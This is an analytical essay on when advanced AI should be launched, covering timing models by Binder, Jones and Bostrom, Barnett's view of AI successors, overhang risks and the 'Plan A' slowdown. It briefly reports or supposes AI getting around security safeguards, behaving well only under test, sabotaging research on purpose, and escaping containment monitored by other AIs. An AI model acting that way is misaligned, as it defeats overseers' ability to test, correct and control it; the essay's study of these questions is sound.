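The case for faster growth also assumes that all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case where dangerous technology accelerates but safety measures do not, and the chance of long-run survival falls from a positive number to zero. Speeding up AI alone is closer to this case than to their main model. They also assume that governments make sensible trade-offs between consumption and safety. In an online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of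 falling behind a rival can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become. This is a serious problem for a model in which wealth brings safety, and AI is an obvious candidate for such a race.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but beyond it they have to choose between faster growth and lower risk. The result counts against trying to make humanity safe by stopping all technological progress, but it is compatible with slowing one especially dangerous technology.

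### Other threats during the wait

Binder's model from 2021, which led him to accept a launch risk of a few percent, applies the same distinction to superintelligence. While people wait, they may die in a nuclear war or an engineered plague that a superintelligence could have prevented. Waiting also gives them time to make the launch safer. If λ is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, p₀ is the launch risk today and r is the rate at which it falls, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and a launch after *t* years is

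P(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Humanity should wait while the launch risk is above

p* = λ / (λ + r)

and launch once it has fallen that far. The formula closely resembles the one Bostrom later used for people now alive, with the death of humanity in place of the death of an individual.

The recommended wait is much longer for humanity than for people now alive, because humanity is much less likely to die in a given year than a person is. In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so humanity should launch once the launch risk reaches about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, that takes about 29 years. Bostrom's basic model for people now alive gave a wait of eight months at the same rate of safety progress.

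The best time to launch depends mostly on the background risk, which nobody knows. Ord cites fossil evidence that nature alone has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of wiping humanity out. If there were no other threats, the threshold would be about 0.01% and the wait would last more than 70 years. Launching early for humanity's sake therefore makes sense only if people are a great danger to themselves without superintelligence and superintelligence would remove that danger. But if the background risk never falls towards zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the machine is, because waiting forever would mean certain extinction.

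A government that mostly fears for its own survival may launch much earlier. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it would accept a launch risk of up to about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would then lead it to launch at once, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait. Binder warned that spreading such techniques might therefore sometimes increase the danger.

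### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Binder counts only whether humanity survives. The economist Charles Jones also counts how well people live, and asks how large a risk of extinction they should accept for the wealth and health that AI might bring. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a small chance of killing everyone. Jones admits that he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. People should keep using the AI as long as

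v(c) < g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and people should start using the AI.

They should stop once they are rich enough to have too much to lose. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, the γ of Bostrom's model, which here measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's level set at 1. So v reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which makes people about 55 times as rich as they are now. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction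 over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

If γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should then use the AI for about four and a half years and accept a total risk of about 4%. The limit is so much lower because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. If an average American's well-being today is 6, no amount of money can raise it above 7, and it makes little sense to risk everything for so small an improvement.

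The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side of the condition falls to 5, and an average American should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2. But for someone with half the average consumption and a γ of 2, v is only 2.5, so the growth would still be worth the danger.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt the AI, and allows for longer lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, or becomes infinite at once, and mortality may fall by half. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

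| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unless γ is close to 1, longer lives matter far more than even infinite wealth because, as Jones explains, extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Simple arithmetic explains most of the effect. Each year counts for about 2% less than the one before it, half because society discounts the future and half because people die. Halving mortality reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, and that alone justifies a 25% risk.

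Giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk if AI reduces mortality. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. The 91% figure depends on an odd assumption in Jones's model, that the birth rate stays fixed when deaths fall. The population then grows faster for ever, and at a discount rate near zero this growth outweighs everything else. In a simpler example without endless growth, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, which justifies a risk of up to 50%.

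Jones's figure of 50% is compatible with Bostrom's advice that utilitarians should give up almost any amount of time for safety, because Jones compares using AI with never using it, while Bostrom compares an earlier date with a later one. A society that would accept a 30% risk rather than go without AI forever might still do better to wait twenty years and accept a 10% risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, and writes that limits like his apply at that point. His figures therefore measure what would be lost by renouncing AI, and they can't show that a delay would sacrifice too much. Like Bostrom's simplest model, his treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

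The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), covers the same questions, and later work has mostly strengthened the case for caution. Using a related model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people with a γ above 1 should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast the economy grows. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) adds the option of pausing to Jones's model. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) turns to the cost of making AI safer, starting from what the United States in effect spent to save lives during the Covid-19 pandemic.

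### What if AI carried on without us?

Bostrom's argument for safety, like Binder's model, assumes that almost everything valuable would end with humanity. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks utilitarians aren't justified in assuming this. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave Earth without civilisation, but AIs that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies themselves. If those AIs had experiences and preferences, they could still fill the supercluster with worthwhile non-human lives.

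Barnett argues that the usual long-run case for delaying AI rests on an unspoken wish to preserve the human species. Utilitarianism doesn't support that wish, because it gives no being extra weight for its species. He compares a takeover by AI to the succession of generations, in which everyone now alive dies and other people, with different values, inherit the world. He agrees that a violent takeover would be terrible for its victims, but thinks the interests of people now alive favour speed. He calculates that if a ten-year pause cut the risk from 2% to 1%, about 680 million people (more than 8% of the world's population) would die during it of causes that AI might have prevented.

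The most effective reply to Barnett starts from his own utilitarian premises. Suppose a civilisation of AIs would be worth 99% as much as one shaped by humans. A takeover would then destroy only 1% of the future's value, but that would still be an astronomical loss. By Bostrom's reckoning, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would be worth about 100,000 years of delay. The long-run reason for delay disappears only if the AI civilisation would be worth almost exactly as much as the human one, or more. If it were worth more, a consistent utilitarian should hope for a takeover, and Barnett does not go that far.

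Barnett responds that nobody has shown AI civilisation to be worth less. He says it might be better or worse, and recommends suspending judgement. But anyone who has to choose a launch date needs some estimate, and the uncertainty is greater for AIs, because people know that humans have experiences but don't know whether AIs will. If AIs don't, a universe full of them may be worth nothing. Barnett notes that many people worried about AI think consciousness depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of, and so expect advanced AIs to be conscious. He adds that people who fear a takeover already assume AIs will have preferences. One critic answered that a system can act as if it had preferences without having any that matter morally. A chess program, for example, pursues checkmate, but as far as anyone knows it doesn't mind losing.

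The critics also argued that AIs would probably value different things than humans do. Children share their parents' biology and much of their culture, so they tend to share many of their values. Barnett replied that human training data and methods will presumably shape the AIs that people actually build, so he isn't sure the next human generation would share our values much more closely than those AIs would. But if an AI killed its makers to seize power, that would suggest this shaping had failed.

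Other critics rejected the utilitarian premise. One said he valued the continuation of human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another thought people living now have inherited obligations to the generations that follow and have no right to trade away their descendants' influence. Both critics concede Barnett's narrower claim, since they add premises that utilitarianism doesn't contain. This concession is a problem only for people who want to defend delay on utilitarian grounds alone.

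Barnett doubts that the wish to preserve humanity is as common as his critics suppose. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive has a century of bliss and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the second, everyone now alive has two years of misery and then dies in pain, and new humans take over. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the example pairs the survival of the species with horrible suffering. It shows that people also care about other things, but not how much they would give up for humanity to continue.

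Delay also keeps both futures possible. If people in 2100 concluded that AIs would make worthy successors, they could still create them, but nobody could undo a takeover that turned out to be a mistake. Barnett's argument gives utilitarians a reason to find out what the lives of AIs would be like, but little reason to hurry before they know.

### Present problems first

Some people distrust the whole calculation and would rather deal with problems that exist now. If reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a billion can justify a year's delay, the decision rests on an effect far too small to measure. Nobody can tell whether an ordinary policy changes the risk by that much, or even whether it raises or lowers the risk. People can, however, count the results of a programme that treats malaria.

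The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more exact objection. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) describes his paper as a challenge to the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. Humanity probably won't last millions of years if later centuries are as dangerous as this one, yet people who think this century is very dangerous often expect the benefits of surviving it to last that long. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would add only a fifth, and reducing it from 20% to 19% would add five years, whereas Bostrom values a one-point reduction at ten million years.

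Five years of civilisation for the whole world is still a large benefit, but it no longer outweighs every other consideration. This calculation assumes that the danger never passes. Bostrom's figure applies again if humanity is in a brief period of unusual danger and will be safe afterwards. Thorstad complains that people have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their Kuznets curve partly as an answer, and consider their current model robust to his criticism of an earlier draft. The curve gives a reason why richer societies might become safer, but only if they want safety more than they want to beat their rivals.

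Thorstad also doubts the estimates of the danger from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the common argument that AIs will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Money is useful for most of his goals too, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Those who predict catastrophe must therefore show that AIs would probably pursue power so far, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical one establishes this.

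He is right that the step from useful AI to catastrophic AI needs an argument, but his evidence that AIs won't take that step is weaker. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A system can give good answers about ethics and still act badly when it has a task to complete, as a more powerful OpenAI model did in 2026 when it got around the company's security safeguards. That is a long way from seeking control of the world, but an unproven danger may still be likely enough to matter.

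In a 2003 paper, Bostrom considered how much extinction would matter to people who care only about those already alive. If nobody alive could expect a vastly longer life, he wrote, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk of extinction would then be very important, but it wouldn't automatically come first. What someone should work on would depend on where she could do the most good.

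Putting present problems first doesn't make the danger from AI negligible, however. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, more than the 62 million people who now die in a year from all causes. Someone could dismiss that danger only by believing that the true probability is far lower. Concern for present problems also doesn't settle how fast AI should arrive, because AI might relieve disease and poverty. A doctor who expects AI to produce a malaria vaccine within five years has a strong reason to resist a delay. If she thinks ordinary research would produce the vaccine just as quickly, a delay would do her patients little harm, and even a small risk to their lives is a reason to wait.

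## Whether a delay makes AI safer

Bostrom and Binder assume that the risk of launching advanced AI falls by a steady fraction each year, and work out how long to wait. If the risk didn't fall, a delay would lead to deaths without making anyone safer. If waiting made the eventual launch more dangerous, the delay would be a mistake even for someone who gave those deaths no weight.

### How waiting could reduce the risk

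Waiting helps only if people do something useful with the time. The main candidate is research on *alignment*, the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. Hiring more people speeds up only part of this work, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Testing takes time too. A developer with a month before release can check how a model handles tasks that last a few hours, but can't find out how it would behave after a year of running a business.

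Governments also need time to write rules and train inspectors, and schools and employers need time to adjust. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants a long slowdown, makes this argument in Axios' *First look*. He thinks that if superintelligence arrives later, society will have longer to prepare and to solve the problems it raises.

A delay achieves much less if it slows safety work as much as development. If a company takes four years instead of two to build a system, but its safety team also works at half speed, it ends up with the same system and the same safeguards.

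The timing of a delay also matters. One argument against slowing down that Grace collects is that researchers do their best safety work just before a dangerous system exists, because only then can they see what they are dealing with. On this view, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can and then stop. A more pessimistic version holds that safety work done far in advance is nearly useless, so an early delay would do little harm or good.

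### What could cancel the gain

Suppose a government bans the training of more capable models for two years, but chip factories keep running and researchers keep inventing better methods. When the ban ends, developers can use the accumulated computing power and methods, called an *overhang*, to make a sudden jump. If superintelligence was four generations of AI away and each would have taken a year to build, the overhang might let developers finish each one in six months. Superintelligence would then arrive on the same date as without the ban, and people would have had half as long to learn from each generation. Bostrom adds an extreme case in which the ban holds until a superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and no government can control it.

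A pause may also put less careful developers in the lead. Imagine that the leading company could launch today with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and launch with an 8% risk. Its nearest rival would launch with a 30% risk. Waiting makes the world safer only if the rival has less than about a 9% chance of launching first.

Bostrom worries about bans that exempt national security, because AI work would then move from companies to armed forces. He thinks this could lead to more emphasis on weapons, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. An international agreement might drive cheats into secret programmes, and accusations of cheating might start a conflict even if nobody had cheated. A long pause would also expose people for longer to misuse of existing AI.

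If governments pause AI too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse another when it would help. Hasty regulation might keep safety staff busy with paperwork. Calls for a pause could also backfire even if no pause follows, for example if the leading companies responded by playing down the risk and sidelining the researchers who worry about it.

Bostrom considers many of these outcomes quite plausible but doesn't estimate their probabilities. Several depend on how governments design the pause. A ban that also froze chip production would create less overhang, and one that included the rival company would not give that company the lead. He notes that even a failed campaign might do some good, because governments could fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

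### Pausing before or after AGI exists

Bostrom's single-date timing model treats a year of safety research as equally productive whenever it happens. He later divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any further time during which developers have the system but hold it back.

In Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can study the real one, change it, raise its abilities gradually and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems. He divides Phase 2 into four sub-phases:

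- In 2a, which lasts weeks or months, safety improves very rapidly.
- In 2b, which lasts about a year, progress is still fast, but researchers have already made the most obvious improvements.
- In 2c, which lasts several years, progress slows to roughly its rate before AGI.
- In 2d, which has no end, only basic research or a wholly new design can reduce the risk further, and progress is very slow.

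The risk at launch is

p = p₀e^(−R)

where p₀ is the risk at the outset and R adds up, over all the phases so far, the rate of safety progress in each phase multiplied by the time spent in it. Bostrom runs eight scenarios with different rates. The table uses an invented set of rates to show how the model works, and starts from a risk of 20% when AGI becomes available.

| Sub-phase | Length | Safety progress per year | Risk at the end |
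|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 90% | 11.2% |
| 2b | 1 year | 50% | 5.6% |
| 2c | 3 years | 5% | 4.8% |
| 2d | first 10 years | 1% | 4.4% |

For people alive today, the best time to launch is after fifteen months, at the end of 2b. Until then, each month of work removes enough risk to outweigh the deaths during that month, but afterwards it doesn't. With these rates, fifteen months is the best wait for any starting risk above about 12%, so the best wait depends mostly on when the rapid progress ends and much less on how dangerous the system was at first. Even if the starting risk were 99%, it would be best to launch after fifteen months, at a risk of about 28%, because further waiting would reduce the risk too slowly.

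The same fifteen months would reduce risk far less before AGI. If the risk fell by 5% of its value each year, it would drop only from 20% to 18.8%. This is the main reason Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development to an early one. When he adds discounting and risk aversion, the best pause in many of his scenarios still lasts only months or a few years.

He also argues that in many scenarios people should shorten Phase 1 if they can, because reaching AGI sooner brings the windfall sooner and fewer people die before it arrives. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

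That advice is only as good as the second half of it. Suppose that the risk is 50% today and that developers could have AGI either now, through a great effort, or in five years, with ordinary safety progress of 5% a year in the meantime. With the invented rates above, people alive today could expect these average remaining years of life:

| | AGI now | AGI in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch as soon as AGI is available | 700 | 762 |
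| Pause for fifteen months first | 1,167 | 1,073 |

Hurrying is better if developers pause at the end and worse if they don't. In this example, hurrying is worthwhile only if the chance that they will pause is at least about 40%. A company that has just won a race to AGI, with competitors a few months behind, may not be able to wait fifteen months.

The figures also use the model's death rate of 2.5% a year. At the present rate of about 0.8%, the two dates give almost the same life expectancy even if the pause is certain, so the case for hurrying through Phase 1 largely disappears.

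A late pause is short partly because Bostrom counts only people alive today. If only humanity's survival matters and other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, Binder's rule gives a longer wait before launch. With an initial AI risk of 20%, the wait is a little over four years instead of fifteen months. With an initial risk of 50%, it is about 33 years, most of them in the slow final sub-phase.

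Changes in death rates could also alter the best pause. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a war, while new medicines would still have to go through clinical trials. In his model, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. If death rates fell at once to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be somewhat longer at a 3% discount rate. At 1.5%, it could be very long if the risk was still high after the windfall.

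### Letting tests set the date

In another version of the model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the people deciding when to launch know how dangerous the system is. When AGI becomes available, its risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and nobody knows which. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing equals its risk at that moment, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five.

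The seven possible levels of risk average 50% at the start, and safety work cuts this average to 40% by the first test. A reasonable estimate of the risk then drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. Such tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at separating fairly safe ones from moderately dangerous ones. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten.

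If developers can test the system's safety, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Compared with the best fixed pause, this shortens the wait in some cases and lowers the risk at launch in others. The expected pause is still usually short, at most a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous.

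Testing strengthens the case for pausing late, because in this model researchers learn more when they make faster progress. At the invented rates above, they would run five tests in the first fifteen months after AGI, compared with about one every four years at 5% progress a year.

Bostrom points out that testing does little good if decision-makers won't act on the results. A company that has spent billions on a system may look for reasons to ignore a failed test. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well until its makers launched it, and a long run of passes would then give them false confidence.

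### Who does the pausing

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some or all of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because the pressure to resume grows as rivals catch up. If the danger is obvious, a rival that catches up may agree to stop too. But the pause can last only about as long as the lead, and Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months at most. Even a pause that short may be valuable at the right time. In the example above, the first three months after AGI cut the risk from 20% to about 11%, a bigger reduction than the next fourteen years of work would bring.

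A government can impose a longer pause on every company in its country. But a national moratorium may send developers abroad or into military programmes, and officials may keep it in place after it has served its purpose. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it as a practical measure. He thinks it would be better in theory for a government to allow AGI once it meets a safety standard, but doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

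An international ban leaves developers fewer countries to move to than a national one. It may also avoid some of the military dangers of a national ban if it has no exemption for armed forces and inspectors can verify it. But the more effective it is, the greater the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, since the work can't continue in another country. Bostrom also fears that the enforcement system could grow into a worldwide tyranny. If enforcement is loose, only the least cooperative states would continue the work. He sees more promise in a limited deal between the United States and China, in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

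*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. The coalition would track AI chips to enforce the limit, and would also restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI. MIRI wants the halt to last until development can proceed safely, which it thinks could take decades because researchers understand little of what happens inside current systems.

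MIRI argues for stopping early because nobody knows when development will pass a point of no return, which is a serious objection to a late pause. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, and researchers can study the finished AGI for as long as they like before then. If a system could escape or sabotage its makers' work during testing, the months he counts as the most productive could also be the most dangerous. Developers might also not realize they had reached AGI until after they had put it to use.

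An early halt avoids that danger but has to last much longer. If safety research reduced the risk by only 1% a year without more capable systems to study, a 50% risk would still be about 37% after thirty years. The case for a halt lasting decades therefore depends on making much faster safety progress with existing AI, or on finding a safer way to build AI.

### A slowdown lasting a decade

Some people want a slowdown long enough to make a large difference, but still want more capable AI to help with safety research. The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. It presents what they think governments should do as a fictional history, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the aim is to spread the change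 over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan but gives his own views, explains how two countries that don't trust each other could check that neither is cheating on the agreement. They would start with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can require these firms to supply only licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy electricity use. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5% of them.

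The chips then go to licensed data centres, which both sides can audit. Monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop, tracks the work there so that neither side has to rely on anyone's word. Companies continue to compete, but they have to share their research. *total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the central part of the plan, because governments need to see the research before they can decide what to allow. It also describes how the countries might start with a crude emergency deal and improve it over time. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves and which a thief would need in order to copy it.

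From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. Around the mid-2030s, they hold it at the level of the most brilliant people. Millions or even billions of copies of AI systems at that level work on alignment and other problems such as disease.

The governments don't have to trust these AIs. They keep them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also build some deliberately misaligned AIs under strict conditions to learn how far they could get. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such measures wouldn't hold a superintelligence, so the ceiling stays at the human level until researchers have made AI they can trust.

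In the story this happens around 2040. Governments then give trustworthy AIs a veto over the most serious actions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, but Astral Codex Ten says the AIs should take until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

The plan is to finish the essential work within a decade or two rather than delay for as long as possible, because a longer delay carries several risks. Treaties break down, and Astral Codex Ten mentions New START, an agreement between the United States and Russia that limited nuclear weapons and expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might need little more than a decade to build something dangerous with them. Better chips and methods would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI on equipment that inspectors could never find. The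 danger from wars and pandemics would also add up over time.

Plan A and Bostrom's late pause differ in length, but both would use very capable AI to make later systems safer before taking the most dangerous step. They also differ on how long the useful work would take and how many people would die in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario with a cure for cancer by 2035 and the fastest economic growth in history, all before superintelligence. If human-level AI could reduce death rates that quickly, a ten-year slowdown would harm people alive today much less than Bostrom's main model implies. His point about clinical trials is a reason to doubt that death rates could fall so fast, at least in the first few years.

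### If the agreement breaks down

The biggest technical weakness in Plan A is its overhang. The plan holds back software improvements from about 2030, but total computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

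The plan estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a process that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same process could take less than a day. Companies would also have a stock of published methods that the agreement forbids them to use, and a cheat could start using them immediately.

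This overhang makes the agreement harder to keep. A country that suspected its rival of cheating might have very little time to respond, so it might cheat first.

Plan A enforces the deal between the United States and China by letting each country destroy the other's computing power. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the other. If either country breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and bombs the data centres.

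Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Inspectors could be too late if they took even a few days to notice a violation, and the cheating country could use millions of expert-level AIs to fool them. Once a violation was found, the other country would have to act at once, and Forethought worries most that it would choose not to. If the United States cheated, for example, China could either destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or keep its own and join the race.

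Destruction wouldn't improve China's chances in that race. Both countries would still have older chips in storage, but the United States would have far more, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. A leader unsure whether AI was about to escape human control would have good reason to hesitate.

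Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might eventually carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck most of the world's economy before anyone could check it.

A simpler remedy is to freeze the hardware instead. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less overhang, so a broken agreement would be less dangerous. But adding computing power may be a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software. A large model can write out its reasoning in words that people can read, while a smaller model of equal ability may have to reason in a numerical form that they can't. Software also leaks more easily to secret projects than hardware does.

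Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with the hardware freeze because governments could reverse it. If slow software progress proved dangerous, they could build more data centres. But if they had already built the centres and then found that inspections didn't work, they would have to persuade everyone to tear down an enormously valuable industry.

Whether the overhang is worth accepting depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If racing ahead would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race after a failed agreement could hardly make matters worse. But if the risk were only 10% and a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, Plan A might create the explosion it is meant to prevent. Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but warns that it would help China catch up, which could leave a dictatorship dominant if the agreement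 failed.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

The value of a late pause depends heavily on whether advanced AI can help make its successors safe. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents now complete many short research tasks, but METR's staff did not find model-designed evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is safety research, and it requires judgment about what might go wrong.

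Current AI therefore seems more likely to speed up the parts of safety research with clear measures of success, such as writing code and running experiments. This limits the benefit, because if half the work on a project needs human judgment, doing the other half instantly only doubles the speed. Work on making models more capable may gain more, because developers can easily measure whether a new model solves more problems. In that case, the gap between what AI can do and what researchers know how to make safe would widen as AGI approaches.

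This is a reason to slow down before AGI, but it doesn't show that Bostrom's windfall won't come. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work as well as people could presumably design a good evaluation. Today's failures show that the windfall hasn't arrived yet, as people who expect it only with AGI would have predicted.

The company pauses of 2026 give more limited evidence. OpenAI's halt after the breach of its safeguards and Anthropic's postponed training run show that a leading developer can stop for a time without a treaty. Both came before AGI, when Bostrom's model predicts much smaller gains from waiting than in the first months after AGI. Engineers who stop to repair a broken safeguard know what went wrong and can check whether they have fixed it. The time this takes is a poor guide to how long they would need to establish that a system more intelligent than themselves has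 the right goals.

Someone also has to check the safety research that AI produces. A misaligned AI might do the work badly on purpose or recommend a design that would give its successors more power. Even an honest one might make a mistake that no person could spot. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges this problem and describes the hope that researchers can begin with AIs they control, use them to build more trustworthy ones, and eventually replace both with AIs whose good behaviour people can prove mathematically. Nobody knows whether such a proof is possible. Without one, billions of artificial researchers could produce safety arguments much faster than people could find the errors in them.

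## Whether AI can be slowed or refused, and who decides

A fifteen-month pause before launch and a treaty lasting decades both require people to hold back AI they could build. Many people who follow AI doubt that anyone can do this for long. If they are right, nobody can choose the launch date, so working out the best one is pointless. Otherwise, someone has to decide on behalf of everyone whose lives depend on the result.

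### The case that nobody can stop it

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They think that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies people will develop and in what order, and that a ban can delay a technology but can't prevent it. Barnett also doubts that utilitarians should fear a takeover by AI. All three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there. Their business gives them a reason to want the claim to be true, but the claim still has to be judged on the evidence.

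Much of that evidence concerns inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, unaware of each other, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs, cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years, had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army when the Spanish arrived. Barnett and his co-authors estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. If inventions come this soon after they become possible, one inventor's refusal makes little difference.

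Rivalry gives countries a motive to adopt AI, because it could raise output in almost every kind of work and a country that refused it would soon be poorer and weaker than its neighbours. Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail whenever it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

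The number of capable developers makes AI harder to slow. Grace quotes a version of this argument from Yudkowsky, who does not want to hurry AI. He guessed that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the leaders all held back, weaker developers would catch up as chips and published methods improved. Only a complete halt to both hardware and software progress everywhere would remove this deadline.

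The argument from independent invention is weaker than it looks. Bell and Gray both wanted to invent a telephone and no government was trying to stop them, so their race shows how fast people invent things when they try, but little about what happens when they mean to refrain. A list of inventions also leaves out what people could have made but didn't. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

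Failed bans are better evidence, but most of them involved copying existing technology. A smuggler needs only the drawings of a machine that already works. Developers of the first superintelligence would have no working example to copy and would probably need enormous data centres. Once a developer had released or lost such a system, the history of encryption would be a much closer parallel.

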